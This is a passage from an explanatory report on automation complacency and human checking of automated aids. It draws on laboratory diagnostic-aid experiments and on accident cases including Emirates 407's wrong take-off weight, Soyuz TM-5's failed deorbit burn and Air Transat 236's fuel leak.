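Students who had seen an early failure checked more thoroughly, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. The gap did not close as their trust recovered, which shows that reliance on automation does not always follow trust in it.

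It is less clear that the extra checking explains the drop in errors. A difference of five percentage points is small, and the two groups took about the same time to check each diagnosis. Students who knew the aid could be wrong may also have paid more attention to the readings they opened.

Checking doesn't always stay high after a failure. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) studied people in a simulated self-driving car that sometimes needed them to take over. Their trust fell when the automation failed and later recovered fully. They monitored the car more as soon as the failure started, but only until it ended. Drivers of such a car may do other things while it is in control, whereas the Berlin students were told to check every diagnosis. A failure may do more to maintain an existing habit of checking than to create a new one.

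### Practising with an aid that fails

If one failure makes people more careful, instructors could introduce failures on purpose during training, for example in airline simulators. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested how far the benefit of such practice extends, using data from 23 engineering students. During practice, the diagnostic aid failed to raise the alarm for two of ten faults for some students, and the experimenters made sure these students learned of both misses. The other students were only told that the aid might fail, and it worked perfectly during their practice.

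The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It detected and correctly diagnosed nine faults but missed the tenth. Among students who had only heard about failures, 80% didn't notice this fault before cabin conditions became extreme, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. The practised students had also been looking at the system more often while no alarm was on, making about 19 clicks a minute against 14 for the others.

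When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the gap almost disappeared, with 22% of the unpractised students and 18% of the practised ones failing to notice it. The unpractised students had evidently learned from one real miss most of what the others had learned in practice. If the second fault had just been easier to spot, the practised students should have improved too.

For the last fault of the session, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students followed it, and practice with missed alarms made no difference. Nor had it made them check the earlier diagnoses any more thoroughly. What did matter was the student's own habits. Those who caught the false diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, and those who followed it had opened 49%. (These percentages include readings that were useful but not essential, so they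 look lower than the scores in the 2012 experiments.)

Bahner and her colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment with the reverse result. Students who had practised with false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't look at the system any more often when no alarm was on. Each kind of practice improved only the kind of checking it exercised.

People did not lose confidence in the whole aid when one part of it failed, which is in one way a good sign. They judged the alarm and the diagnosis separately, each on its own record, and that is sensible. It is less convenient for instructors, because a training programme would have to include a failure of every important function; a crew that had practised with missed alarms would be no better prepared for a false fire message.

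All the students in Manzey's two experiments had heard that the aid could be wrong. Among those who had never seen it fail, more than two-fifths in the first experiment and about a fifth in the second still followed its first false diagnosis. Students who had experienced its failures made fewer of these errors than those who had only been warned, but they still made some. The results therefore don't contradict the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which found that simple practice, training and instructions did not prevent complacency and bias. Practising with an aid that works gives people more reasons to depend on it, and instructions don't show them what a failure looks like.

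### A night without sleep

The Berlin group tested whether tired people rely more heavily on the aid. Each of 32 students worked with it once during the day and once between 4 and 8 in the morning, after they had been awake for more than 20 hours. The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis at the end of the second session, which took place during the day for half of the students and at night for the other half.

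Seven of the 16 students who met the wrong diagnosis by day followed it, but only one of the 16 who met it at night did. The students had checked more thoroughly at night. They opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% by day, and took about three seconds longer over each diagnosis. They seem to have known they were impaired and compensated for it.

But the students found the work harder at night and responded more slowly to the communication symbol. After losing the aid, those who had used its most automated version had more trouble returning to manual work at night than during the day.

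This is a reason not to assume that a tired crew will check less, but it is weak evidence about cases like the San Francisco accident, where the NTSB listed fatigue among the contributing factors. The students had one night of lost sleep, a steady supply of faults to keep them busy, and presumably some idea of what the researchers were studying. Pilots at the end of a long, uneventful flight have much less to keep them awake.

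### From the laboratory to a crew

AutoCAMS is closer to real work than most laboratory tasks because its participants spent hours learning how the system behaves and understood why a reading mattered. But they were students, and a wrong repair order put no one in danger. They also worked alone, without a crewmate or mission control to question the diagnosis. An astronaut would probably take a warning about the cabin air more seriously, though the professional pilots in NASA's simulator readily followed a false fire message.

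Faults occurred every few minutes in these experiments, and the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis within hours. On a spacecraft or an airliner, a crew might fly for years before seeing one. Constant practice kept the students' diagnostic skills fresh. A crew that rarely saw a fault might be worse at judging the aid and at managing without it.

These experiments did not test whether the benefit of training with failures would last through the months between pilots' simulator sessions. In the second experiment, the students who benefited had seen the aid fail no more than about two hours earlier.

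## Wrong take-off figures: Emirates 407 and later cases

Before every take-off, airline pilots rely on a computer to calculate speeds and thrust from numbers that somebody has to enter. The computer rarely makes a calculation error, but if a pilot types the wrong weight, its results will be correct for an aircraft of that weight.

The computer gives the crew three speeds. Up to the decision speed, they can still stop on the runway. At the rotation speed, the pilot flying raises the nose. The take-off safety speed is the lowest at which the aircraft can climb safely if an engine has failed. Full thrust wears the engines and many take-offs don't need it, so the computer also works out how far the crew can reduce thrust. On an Airbus, the crew enter an air temperature higher than the real one, and the engines produce only as much thrust as they would on a day that hot.

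### Emirates 407

On the night of 20 March 2009, an Emirates Airbus A340-500 was about to leave Melbourne for Dubai with 275 people aboard. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), the aircraft's flight management computer held the correct take-off weight, 361.9 tonnes. The first officer meant to add a tonne for last-minute changes and enter 362.9 into the laptop that calculated the take-off figures. He typed 262.9 instead, most likely because he hit the 2 key rather than the 3 beside it.

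The investigators later entered both weights into one of the aircraft's laptops:

| | 262.9 tonnes (typed) | 362.9 tonnes (intended) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision speed | 143 knots | 149 knots |
| Rotation speed | 145 knots | 161 knots |
| Take-off safety speed | 154 knots | 173 knots |
| Temperature for reduced thrust | 74°C | 43°C |
| "Green dot" speed | 225 knots | 265 knots |

The green dot speed is the aircraft's most efficient speed with the flaps and wheels retracted. It depends only on weight and altitude, so it is a good test of whether the laptop is using the right weight.

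The aircraft began its run with 3,536 metres of runway ahead. Airbus calculated that with the correct settings it would have reached 149 knots in 1,710 metres. It took 2,418 metres to reach 144 knots. Ignoring the wind, that means its acceleration was about a third lower than it should have been. None of the four pilots in the cockpit, including a relief crew for the long flight, noticed the slow acceleration.

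When the captain told the first officer to raise the nose, about 1,040 metres of runway remained. The aircraft was too slow to fly, and its tail struck the runway. The captain selected full thrust less than 60 metres before the end. The A340 lifted off beyond the runway and hit a light and several antennas, which disabled the airport's instrument landing system.

Nobody was hurt. The runway had worn through the skin under the tail, and the bulkhead that holds in the cabin air had cracked, so the cabin would not pressurise. About five minutes after lift-off, the crew opened the laptop to plan their landing and saw that the take-off weight entered in it was 100 tonnes too low. This time they made three independent calculations, using both the laptop and a handbook. They dumped fuel and landed safely about an hour after take-off.

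### Why five checks missed 100 tonnes

Emirates' procedure included five checks that should have caught a wrong weight:

| Check | What the pilots had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the laptop | Captain silently checks the data the first officer typed | Captain began it but was probably distracted |
| Spoken comparison | Compare the laptop's weight with the flight management computer's | Pilots left it out |
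| Take-off data check | Each silently compares the flight management computer's weight with the one on the flight plan | No record of whether they did it |
| Loadsheet confirmation | First officer reads both weights aloud | He read 362.9, although the flight plan had 262.9 |
| Green dot speed | Compare the two computers' speeds, which should agree within 2 knots | Captain accepted 265 knots against 225 |

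The captain reviewed the laptop while the first officer was preparing to read a clearance back to air traffic control. The two had just been discussing a confusing part of the departure route, and both answered a remark from another person in the cockpit. The captain may have moved on without realising that he hadn't finished. The silent comparison that followed could easily have seemed unnecessary, because it repeated one the pilots were supposed to have just made aloud.

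The first officer came closest to finding the mistake. He had copied 262.9 from the laptop onto the flight plan. When he read it out, he said 326.9, then corrected himself to 362.9. He thought he had miscopied the number, so he changed the handwritten 2 to a 3. This hid the error, because the sheet now showed the correct weight but the speeds on it still came from the lower one.

For the last check, the captain should have had the laptop's green dot speed written on his flight plan. The form had no space for it, and he said he normally used a separate piece of paper. He had read out 225 knots about a minute earlier, and the first officer had answered "checked", perhaps automatically. When the first officer read 265 from the flight management computer, the captain hesitated and said "yes". Investigators suggested that he was looking for a small difference in the last digit, which was 5 in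 both numbers. When checking weights, the first officer similarly looked at the right-hand digits, where he had seen most errors before.

Two other steps could not have caught the error even if the pilots had done them perfectly. In one, the captain read out the speeds he had entered in the flight management computer, and the first officer compared them with the flight plan. Both sets had come from the laptop, so they agreed. In the other, the first officer reviewed the airline's loadsheet, which correctly stated the aircraft's weight and balance. A check can expose a wrong input only by comparing that input, or something calculated from it, with a figure from another source.

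Emirates' guidance let captains take the green dot speed from the handbook instead of the laptop. A captain who looked it up using the correct weight would have found that it matched the flight management computer, but the match would not have shown whether the laptop's figures were correct.

The captain told investigators that the laptop's figures were "always right", and he had good reason to trust its arithmetic. The first officer noticed that the temperature looked high and meant to check it, but he got distracted and assumed that a later check would catch any mistake. Both had seen the procedure catch errors before, and the ATSB thought that this trust had made them less critical of the figures. That fits automation complacency, although the distractions alone might explain why they missed the error. The crew were not in a hurry, since they left the gate seven minutes early, and investigators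 found no sign that fatigue had affected them.

### Independent checks and repeated checks

Suppose pilots make 1,000 typing errors and a check catches 90% of them, leaving 100. A second, independent check that is equally good catches 90 of those, leaving 10, or 1% of the original errors. If the second check only repeats the first, it may miss the same errors, leaving all 100, or 10%. For example, a second pilot who repeats the laptop's calculation with the same wrong weight checks the arithmetic but not the weight.

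Checks that use different information can still fail together. Suppose a crew makes two checks. On nine flights in ten the cockpit is calm and each check catches 95% of errors, but on the tenth it is so busy that each catches only 45%. Each check catches 90% of errors on average, but together they miss about 3.3%, more than three times the 1% that two independent checks would miss. Over nine-tenths of those misses occur on the busy flights. In Melbourne, the same distractions could have weakened several checks at once.

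A catch rate of 90% may also be optimistic. The ATSB cites a 2004 observational study by Thomas, Petrilli and Dawson in which airline crews detected fewer than half of their errors, and defences such as checklists caught only 0.8%. But the study covered errors of every kind, and crews may well take more care over a take-off weight.

### Twenty years of similar errors

The ATSB's *Take-off performance calculation and entry errors* (2011) lists 31 accidents and incidents involving wrong take-off figures between January 1989 and June 2009. The list includes only cases that investigators knew about. A French study published in 2008 found that such errors were frequent but that airlines' and crews' defences generally caught them. The worst of the 31 cases occurred at Halifax, Canada, in 2004, when the crew of a Boeing 747 freighter used the weight from the previous flight. The aircraft overran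 the runway and hit an earth bank, killing all seven people aboard.

At Auckland in 2003, another 747 crew made almost the same mistake as the Emirates first officer, writing 247,400 kilograms instead of 347,400. The flight management computer had the right weight and had calculated its own speeds, but the captain replaced them with the lower speeds from the crew's take-off card. The computer gave no warning, although the difference was about 20 knots.

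At Shanghai in 2005, the crew of an A340 entered the aircraft's weight without its fuel. The captain noticed that two of the speeds were unusually close together, but he believed the software had a safeguard like the one he remembered from the Boeing 767. The software had no such safeguard and accepted unrealistically low weights.

Noticing one error can also distract a crew from another. At Copenhagen in 1999, a relief pilot on a 767 spotted a wrong figure for the aircraft's balance. The crew corrected it but missed the wrong weight, possibly because the interruption kept them from checking the rest. The tails of all three aircraft struck the runway.

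### Later cases

Calculating take-off figures for the wrong starting point on the runway can be as dangerous as using the wrong weight. In August 2016, a Jet Airways Boeing 777 took off from an intersection partway along a runway at London Heathrow, with thrust calculated for the full length. It was 16 feet above the ground at the runway's end, according to Aerossurance's *Investigation into Jet Airways B777 VT-JEK Serious Incident at Heathrow* (2018). An Airbus A320 crew made the same kind of mistake at London Luton in June 2025. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2026) found that the crew did not notice it during the take-off run. The airline discovered it later that day through routine analysis of flight data.

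A crew can also have the right figures and fail to set them. At Kuusamo, Finland, in December 2021, the pilots of a Boeing 737 left the thrust at 70%, a setting for running up the engines, when they needed 89%. The AAIB found that the co-pilot had been startled when the aircraft began to move and had not pressed the button that sets take-off thrust. The crew noticed the error at 250 feet and corrected the thrust.

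On 4 March 2024, a Boeing 737-800 left Bristol for Gran Canaria with 169 people aboard. The AAIB's *Boeing 737-8K5, G-FDZS* (2024) reports that the crew had calculated and entered the take-off figures correctly. When the pilot flying pressed the button for take-off thrust, the autothrottle disconnected, probably because one of its motors was getting too little voltage. The other pilot switched it back on almost immediately, but it returned in an "armed" mode that does not move the thrust levers. The pilot flying had meanwhile pushed the levers partway by hand, and both pilots expected the autothrottle to move them the rest of the way. The engines' fan speed, which pilots use as a measure of thrust, stayed at 84.5% instead of 92.8%.

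The procedure required the crew to set the thrust by 60 knots and check it at 80. The pilot flying was busy keeping the aircraft on the centreline and thought he had probably not looked at the gauges. The AAIB thought the other pilot had probably seen the green target number without registering that the white number, the actual fan speed, was lower. Some of the Berlin students had similarly reported the nitrogen flow that the false diagnosis led them to expect. Both pilots had also recently been flying the 737 MAX almost exclusively, and about 85% would have been the right setting on that aircraft.

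The aircraft left the ground 260 metres before the end of the runway and crossed the end at about 10 feet. It then passed over a main road at about 100 feet, according to the BBC's *Bristol Airport plane flew too low over road*. Boeing's calculations showed that if an engine had failed after the decision speed, the aircraft could not have climbed away without more thrust. The remedy already in Boeing's training manual was to disconnect the autothrottle after any malfunction and set the thrust by hand.

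Both pilots noticed how close the end of the runway was, but they did not add thrust until they reached 450 feet. The AAIB observed that crews in many earlier incidents had also failed to select full thrust. The Emirates captain did select it, partly because he remembered reports of a similar take-off by another of the airline's aircraft. Teaching pilots about past cases may therefore help them recover, though this is only one example.

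### Separate calculations, plausibility limits and automatic comparison

After the Melbourne accident, Emirates began requiring each pilot to calculate the take-off figures independently on a separate laptop. It also gave the green dot speed its own space on the flight plan and trained crews to manage distractions. The Bristol crew's airline also had each pilot make a separate calculation using the loadsheet. Independent calculations are a good defence against typing errors, because two pilots are unlikely to make the same one. They are also more promising than another reminder to check, since the "Verify" prompt in Skitka's experiment had no significant effect.

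Separate calculations do not help if the loadsheet is wrong, or if both pilots plan to use the full runway and then take off from an intersection. Two laptops running the same software can also share a programming fault, and using dissimilar computers reduces that risk.

The Emirates pilots had little basis for judging whether a take-off figure was plausible. They flew three types of Airbus, and in two months their take-off weights had ranged from about 150 to 370 tonnes. Their take-off speeds had varied by more than 50 knots, and all four pilots had seen figures on the A340-500 similar to the wrong ones. They told investigators that the figures had become "just numbers". A fixed minimum weight in the laptop would have had to allow the mistaken 262.9 tonnes, because the same aircraft had recently left Melbourne for Auckland weighing 246.3 tonnes.

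A limit based on the particular flight would work better. The ATSB pointed out that if pilots had to enter the aircraft's weight without fuel and the fuel weight as well as the total, the laptop could check that they added up. The Emirates aircraft weighed 226.6 tonnes without fuel, so the mistaken total of 262.9 tonnes left only about 36 tonnes for fuel, but the aircraft was carrying about 135 tonnes for a 14-hour flight.

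Airbus developed an automatic check called Take-off Securing. The flight management computer calculates the lowest acceptable speeds from the weight the crew have entered in it, and warns them if the speeds they enter do not fit. When Airbus simulated this in 2010 with the figures from Emirates 407, a warning appeared. The check does not depend on the laptop, because the crew enter the weight in the flight management computer separately. Airbus has since put the check into service, and in 2011 it was planning to add another to confirm that the runway is long enough. Neither check would have helped at Bristol, because the figures there were right.

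### Warning crews of slow acceleration

A system that measures acceleration during the take-off run could detect a wrong weight, too little thrust or a dragging brake. In August 2026, a Vietnam Airlines Boeing 787 struck its tail and overran the runway while taking off from Munich. Orient Aviation's *Investigators found brakes activated in Vietnam Airlines Munich incident* (2026) reports that recorders showed braking during the take-off run. Comparing the figures the crew entered could not have detected this braking. Whether a warning based on acceleration would have come in time depends partly on when the braking began, and the investigation continues.

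Pilots are poor at judging acceleration. The Emirates crew thought theirs was normal for a heavy A340. The airspeed indicator shows when an aircraft reaches a given speed, but not whether it has used too much runway. Acceleration also varies widely between normal take-offs because of reduced thrust. On the A340's three previous flights, the peak ranged from 0.176 to 0.317 g (1 g is the acceleration of a falling object), and the heaviest of those take-offs was not the slowest to accelerate. On the accident flight, the peak was 0.125 g.

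Engineers have studied take-off monitors since at least 1954, and accident investigators have recommended them since 1971. In 2011 the FAA told the ATSB that it had considered such systems and found them, given their complexity, "more problematical than reliance on adequate airmanship". That was a weak answer, because none of the four pilots in the accident had felt the problem. EASA said that nobody had yet shown a monitor to be feasible, but it supported a group of experts to examine the options.

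That work stalled in 2015, mainly because the calculations seemed too complex. A full monitor has to predict how each take-off should go, based on factors such as weight, thrust and wind. It must also avoid false alarms, because a crew who abandon a safe take-off at high speed may run off the runway.

After Kuusamo, the AAIB proposed a simpler system, an alert for abnormally low acceleration. This could use data from past take-offs instead of a full prediction. *Safety Recommendation 2022-018* argued that human checks can only be so reliable, and that doing better would probably require technology. In 2023 the AAIB warned that another attempt at a full monitor might stall for the same reasons as before.

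The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *AAIB Report Boeing 737-800, G-JZHL*, a running record of the response, reports that a joint European and American group decided in late 2024 that take-off monitoring technology had advanced enough for a standard. The group is now reviewing a draft and aims to publish it by the end of March 2027, when EASA is due to add take-off monitoring to its certification rules for large aircraft. Airbus already offers its own monitor on the A350, but most airliners have none. Any requirement to fit one in Britain would need further consultation.

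In the meantime, airlines can check their data after each flight for slow take-offs. The operator of the Bristol aircraft compared the plane's acceleration with that of other 737s leaving the same airport and found it far below the range expected to contain 99.7% of them. The Civil Aviation Authority studied four years of another operator's data and concluded that it could not set one threshold for everyone. It proposed that airlines investigate any take-off with an acceleration more than three standard deviations from their average, and it issued a safety notice on take-off performance in July 2026. If accelerations follow a normal distribution, about one take-off in 740 will fall that far below the average by chance. An analyst can easily check those cases the next day, but a cockpit alarm that gave false warnings that often would be dangerous.

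## Soyuz TM-5's failed return from orbit in 1988

When the Soviet spacecraft Soyuz TM-5 was returning from orbit in September 1988, its computer, like the take-off laptop in Melbourne, was using a wrong number. The landing required the braking engine to fire for nearly four minutes, but the computer shut it off after about seven seconds because of the wrong number in its memory. The computer then began a countdown to discarding the engine.

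Vladimir Lyakhov, the commander, was on his third spaceflight. His crewmate, Abdul Ahad Mohmand, was a pilot and the first Afghan in space. They had spent about a week on the Mir space station. According to Spacefacts' *Soyuz TM-6*, they left their own newer spacecraft at Mir as a lifeboat and headed home in Soyuz TM-5, which a Soviet-Bulgarian crew had flown up in June. They had no flight engineer. Lyakhov had trained to fly a Soyuz alone, and Mohmand knew little about operating one.

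A Soyuz has three modules. The orbital module at the front contains the toilet, some living space and the docking gear. The crew sit in the descent module, the only part that returns to Earth. The propulsion module behind them contains the main engine. To land, the spacecraft points this engine forward and fires it to slow by about 115 metres per second, enough for its path to dip into the atmosphere. The propulsion module drops away about 20 minutes later. In 1988 crews discarded the orbital module before the braking burn, so Lyakhov and Mohmand no longer had theirs when the trouble started.

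### The two attempts on 6 September

The most detailed account is a Russian biography of Lyakhov. Chebanenko (2018), in *Kosmicheskie vysoty Vladimira Lyakhova*, reconstructs some of the dialogue like a novelist, but also gives times to the second and quotes Lyakhov's recollections at length. His clock runs an hour behind the Moscow time in the newspapers, probably because it ignores summer time. In Moscow time, the sequence was:

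| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:23:38 | Alarm shows that the spacecraft has lost its orientation; "ready" light goes out |
| 05:24:08 | Engine should fire but does not |
| 05:31:10 | Engine fires by itself; Lyakhov switches it off within about six seconds |
| 08:35:34 | Second attempt: engine fires on time and stops after seven seconds |
| 08:35:50 | Lyakhov restarts it; it runs for 14 seconds |
| 08:36:06 | Lyakhov restarts it again; it runs for 33 seconds, until another alarm |
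| 08:36:49 | Countdown to separation begins |
| 08:57 | Radio contact with mission control resumes |
| 08:57:47 | A sound and a light announce the last 2 minutes 14 seconds |
| 08:58:42 | Lyakhov cancels the sequence |

By these figures, the modules were 79 seconds from separating.

The first fault was in the orientation system. An infrared sensor locates the Earth by its warmth, and the computer would not fire the engine until the sensor confirmed that the spacecraft was pointing the right way. Half a minute before the burn, the spacecraft crossed from night into day. Soviet officials said at the time that the sun's rays had prevented the sensor from working, according to *2 Cosmonauts Return Safely After 2 Failures* (Los Angeles Times, 1988). The cosmonaut Alexander Misurkin writes in *Less Than a Minute to Disaster. And a Lesson from Dzhanibekov* (2026) that the sensor mistook the line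 between day and night for the horizon. Lyakhov later complained that the sensor was already known to be faulty on this spacecraft. If he was right, mission control ignored a warning, but the claim seems to rest on his word.

When the sensor recovered, the computer fired the engine seven minutes late. Every second of delay moves the landing point by nearly eight kilometres, so the crew would have overshot by roughly 3,000 kilometres. The newspaper Izvestia put the overshoot at 700 or 800 kilometres and said the crew might have come down in China. The Chinese border is more than 1,000 kilometres from Arkalyk, the planned landing area, so the larger estimate is more consistent with a landing in China. Switching the engine off was the right decision.

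### A number left over from June

Mission control decided to try again two orbits later. Chebanenko writes that controllers misunderstood Lyakhov's hurried report and believed the engine had never fired, so they sent up data that did not include a new value for the braking burn. But the engine had fired briefly, and the computer now held a value of 3 metres per second, left over from the June flight's approach to Mir, instead of the original 115.

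The length of the burn supports this. According to Chebanenko, the engine takes 214 seconds to slow the spacecraft by 115 metres per second. At that rate, slowing it by 3 metres per second takes about 5.6 seconds. The Soviet news agency Tass reported a burn of six seconds, and Chebanenko gives seven.

Alexander Alexandrov, a cosmonaut at mission control, told reporters very early on that the automatic equipment had not been fully reset after the first attempt. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Izvestia was soon asking why the computer had supplied data from an earlier flight. In *Mir Hardware Heritage*, NASA's history of the Soviet hardware, Portree (1995) writes that the computer was using the June mission's docking software, and that neither the cosmonauts nor mission control knew it. The computer more likely used a single old value than a whole docking program, because docking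 does not involve separating the modules.

It is less certain when the old value took effect. Portree implies that the docking software was in use from the start, while Chebanenko puts the change after the first attempt. The first burn doesn't show which account is right because Lyakhov stopped it so soon.

### Why the engine was about to drop away

The computer ended a burn when the spacecraft's speed had changed by the amount stored in its memory. It was then programmed to wait about 20 minutes and separate the modules. That order was correct for a real landing, since a spacecraft that has braked properly no longer needs its engine. But the sequence included no check that the spacecraft had slowed enough to come down, so the computer treated a burn of 3 metres per second as a success.

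Separation would almost certainly have killed both men. The descent module had no engine that could bring it out of orbit, and its air would have lasted only hours. The spacecraft would have taken ten days or more to fall out of orbit by itself.

Wikipedia's *Soyuz TM-5* (2008) reports another explanation from the space historian James Oberg. To restart the descent program, Lyakhov had to tell the computer to ignore the first shutdown, and the computer then continued as if the first burn had succeeded. That could explain the countdown but not why the engine stopped after six or seven seconds, while the leftover value explains both.

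Sources also disagree about the engine firings. Portree lists three, of 3, 6 and 60 seconds. Misurkin writes that Lyakhov stopped the first after 3 seconds, and gives 7, 14 and 28 seconds for the second attempt. The last three firings in Chebanenko's account total 54 seconds. Lyakhov radioed that the engine "worked 60 seconds and shut off", according to an Associated Press report in The Daily Tar Heel (1988). Portree's 60-second firing is therefore probably Lyakhov's rough total for several short ones. The accounts agree that the first burn was late, that the computer cut the second short, and that the engine was restarted by hand at least once.

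### Who stopped the countdown

Neither the first newspaper reports nor the coverage of Lyakhov's press conference two days later mentions the countdown. Later accounts contain three different versions of who noticed it.

Lyakhov said he was reporting to mission control when the separation light came on. He asked permission to cancel the sequence, then asked whether he could disconnect the heat sensors, which would trigger separation if the timer failed. He got no answer to either request and cancelled the whole sequence without permission. In Oberg's version, Mohmand had ignored an instruction to sit back and was scanning the displays when he saw that separation was less than a minute away. Misurkin credits mission control, where specialists read the incoming data, understood the danger within seconds and told Lyakhov to abort.

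All three agree that Lyakhov gave the command with very little time left. In his own account, which is the most precise, he acted without waiting for permission, and he does the same in another Russian history that Chebanenko quotes. But he had an obvious interest in how people remembered the episode. Valery Sharov, a cosmonaut candidate, wrote that Lyakhov agreed the command with the ground before giving it. Since a light and a sound announced the separation program, both men could have noticed it at about the same time, and the evidence doesn't establish who was first.

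### What the crew and mission control could see

During the first attempt, Lyakhov had good information from instruments other than the orientation sensor. A clock showed how late the burn was, and a small globe on the panel showed where the capsule would land if braking began at that moment. During the second attempt, the crew felt the engine stop and knew it should have run for more than three minutes, so they could tell that the burn had failed, but not why.

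Mission control was worse off in some ways, because it received data only when the spacecraft was within range of a ground station or a tracking ship. By Lyakhov's account, he had no contact between the second attempt and 08:57. Controllers therefore had about three minutes to understand four firings, two alarms and a countdown. NASA offered its tracking network, which could have kept constant contact with the spacecraft, but the Soviet side at first declined.

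The controllers had more time than the crew, about three hours, to compare the braking value in the computer with the value the landing required, but nobody appears to have done so.

Lyakhov recalled insisting on checking the commands himself before the third attempt. Valery Ryumin, the flight director, told him this was unnecessary because the spacecraft had confirmed receiving them. That confirmation showed only that the commands had arrived, not that they were correct. Lyakhov answered that mission control had already loaded the data once. He checked the commands and found a braking value of 102, the figure controllers had given him.

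### Lyakhov's admission

On 8 September Lyakhov told journalists that "errors were made by the commander", and Soviet television broadcast his remarks that evening. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soyuz Skipper Admits He Made an Error*, he meant his decision to restart the engine after the computer had shut it down. He said he had very much wanted to start the landing and had realised "in the back of my mind" that restarting would cause complications.

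Restarting the engine was an error. With the automatic stabilisation off, it might not have been pointing forwards, and he could have used up the fuel without slowing down enough to land. Under the instructions, a crew who did not understand what the automation was doing was supposed to cancel the sequence and wait for radio contact, which would also have stopped the countdown to separation. By luck, the restarts may have delayed separation by almost a minute, because the countdown seems to have begun again after the last one.

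Izvestia suggested that Lyakhov should have taken manual control when the automatic system failed. Vladimir Dzhanibekov, the head of cosmonaut training, replied in Pravda that the crew's training had not covered such a situation. Viktor Blagov, the deputy flight director, said there had been no need to hurry, since backup landing sites were available, but that Lyakhov's decision was understandable "in a purely human way". Misurkin attributes the decision to tunnel vision after a night of one strange event after another. Just after undocking, for example, the spacecraft had begun to spin close to Mir because Lyakhov had chosen the wrong control setting and left a set of motion sensors off.

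The public admission made the episode look more like one man's mistake than it was. Lyakhov had not loaded the braking value, nor had he designed the countdown, which could start after a seven-second burn.

### How far this was over-trust

The problems on Soyuz TM-5 came mostly from the sensor, software and procedures. Sunlight disrupted the sensor, the computer fired the engine late instead of cancelling the burn, and the procedure for a second attempt left an old number in place. Lyakhov apologised for restarting the engine, but this was the opposite of over-trust because he overrode the computer.

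Over-trust in the computer probably contributed to the lapse before the second attempt. Mission control and the crew both relied on the computer's data without checking the number that set how long the engine would run, even though the same system had had problems three hours earlier. That fits automation complacency, but a misunderstanding about whether the engine had fired may explain the lapse equally well, and the two explanations are hard to separate in hindsight.

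An earlier instance of over-trust may have occurred when the engine first failed to fire. The written procedure was to cancel the sequence at once. In Chebanenko's telling, Lyakhov proposed this, but Musa Manarov, a cosmonaut on Mir who was helping by radio, advised him to wait because the Soyuz was a clever machine and would cancel the sequence itself. Instead, the Soyuz fired the engine. This exchange would be the clearest example of over-trust in the episode, but it comes from reconstructed dialogue. Lyakhov's quoted recollections confirm only that Manarov had the manual out and asked him to read the alarms aloud.

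### Keeping the orbital module

The two men spent another day in the descent module, in their spacesuits and with no toilet. They left their emergency food and water untouched in case they came down far from help. Early on 7 September the engine fired for the full planned time, and they landed safely in Kazakhstan.

Better braking data would not help with every fault. In December, the next Soyuz crew to return landed three hours late because a computer signalled that its memory was overloaded and stopped the descent preparations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Cosmonauts Return After Year in Space* (1988).

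After Lyakhov's flight, the Soviets changed the landing sequence so that crews kept the orbital module until after the braking burn. Portree notes that older Soyuz craft had done the same. Designers had moved the separation earlier on the previous model, the Soyuz T, because a lighter spacecraft needed about 10% less propellant. With the module still attached, a crew whose burn failed would have a toilet, room to take off their suits and the docking gear they would need to return to a station. The change made a delay much easier to endure, which gave crews less reason to force a landing as Lyakhov had, but it did not stop a computer from discarding the engine too soon.

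## When crews doubted the computer: Air Transat 236 and Qantas 72

Lyakhov restarted his engine without knowing why the computer had shut it off. Airline crews have also had to decide whether to believe their computers, with little time and incomplete information. In 2001 the crew of an Air Transat Airbus A330 disbelieved correct fuel readings, and both engines ran out of fuel over the Atlantic. In 2008 the crew of a Qantas A330 rightly doubted false stall and overspeed warnings.

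### Air Transat 236

On the night of 24 August 2001, Air Transat Flight 236 was flying from Toronto to Lisbon with 306 people aboard. Mechanics had replaced the right engine a few days earlier and fitted a fuel tube and a hydraulic tube from different versions of the engine. According to *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (2004), the report by Portugal's accident investigators (GPIAA), the two tubes touched and the fuel tube broke.

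| Time (UTC) | Fuel on board | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 04:38 | 23.7 tonnes | Leak begins in the right engine |
| 05:33 | 12.3 tonnes | Message tells the crew to look at the fuel |
| 05:36 | 11.4 tonnes | Crew feed both engines from the left wing |
| 05:45 | 8.7 tonnes | Crew turn towards Lajes, in the Azores |
| 05:54 | 5.9 tonnes | Crew feed both engines from the right wing |
| 06:13 | 0.7 tonnes | Right engine stops |
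| 06:26 | 0 | Left engine stops |
| 06:45 | 0 | Aircraft lands at Lajes |

The first odd readings concerned oil. Fuel cools the oil on this engine, and the leak drew so much fuel through the cooler that the oil temperature dropped. The oil quantity also fell, and the pressure rose. The crew found nothing in their manuals about that combination and suspected the readings were wrong. While they discussed it with the airline's maintenance centre, the fuel computer was moving more than three tonnes of fuel from a tank in the tail into the right wing. This replaced some of the leaked fuel and delayed the message by about 15 minutes.

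The message alerted the crew that the right wing held three tonnes less fuel than the left. The captain followed the balancing procedure from memory. He opened the crossfeed valve, which connects the two sides of the fuel system, and switched off the pumps in the right wing. The left wing now supplied both engines and the leak, so its fuel loss rose from 2.6 tonnes an hour, the normal consumption of one engine, to almost 19. The printed checklist included a warning to use a different procedure if crews suspected a leak, but the captain did not have the checklist in front of him.

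The pilots only then noticed how little fuel they had in total. They checked the flight papers for mistakes and found none. The engines were running normally. Cabin crew looked for fuel streaming from the wings but saw none in the dark. Neither pilot had experienced a fuel leak, in training or in flight, and both concluded that a computer was at fault. They still thought so after the right engine stopped.

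Although the crew did not trust the fuel reading, they turned towards Lajes at 05:45 because it showed too little fuel to reach Lisbon. That decision brought the aircraft within gliding distance of a runway. The captain glided about the last 65 nautical miles and landed hard. Everyone survived, but eighteen people were injured in the evacuation, two of them seriously.

### Adding up the fuel

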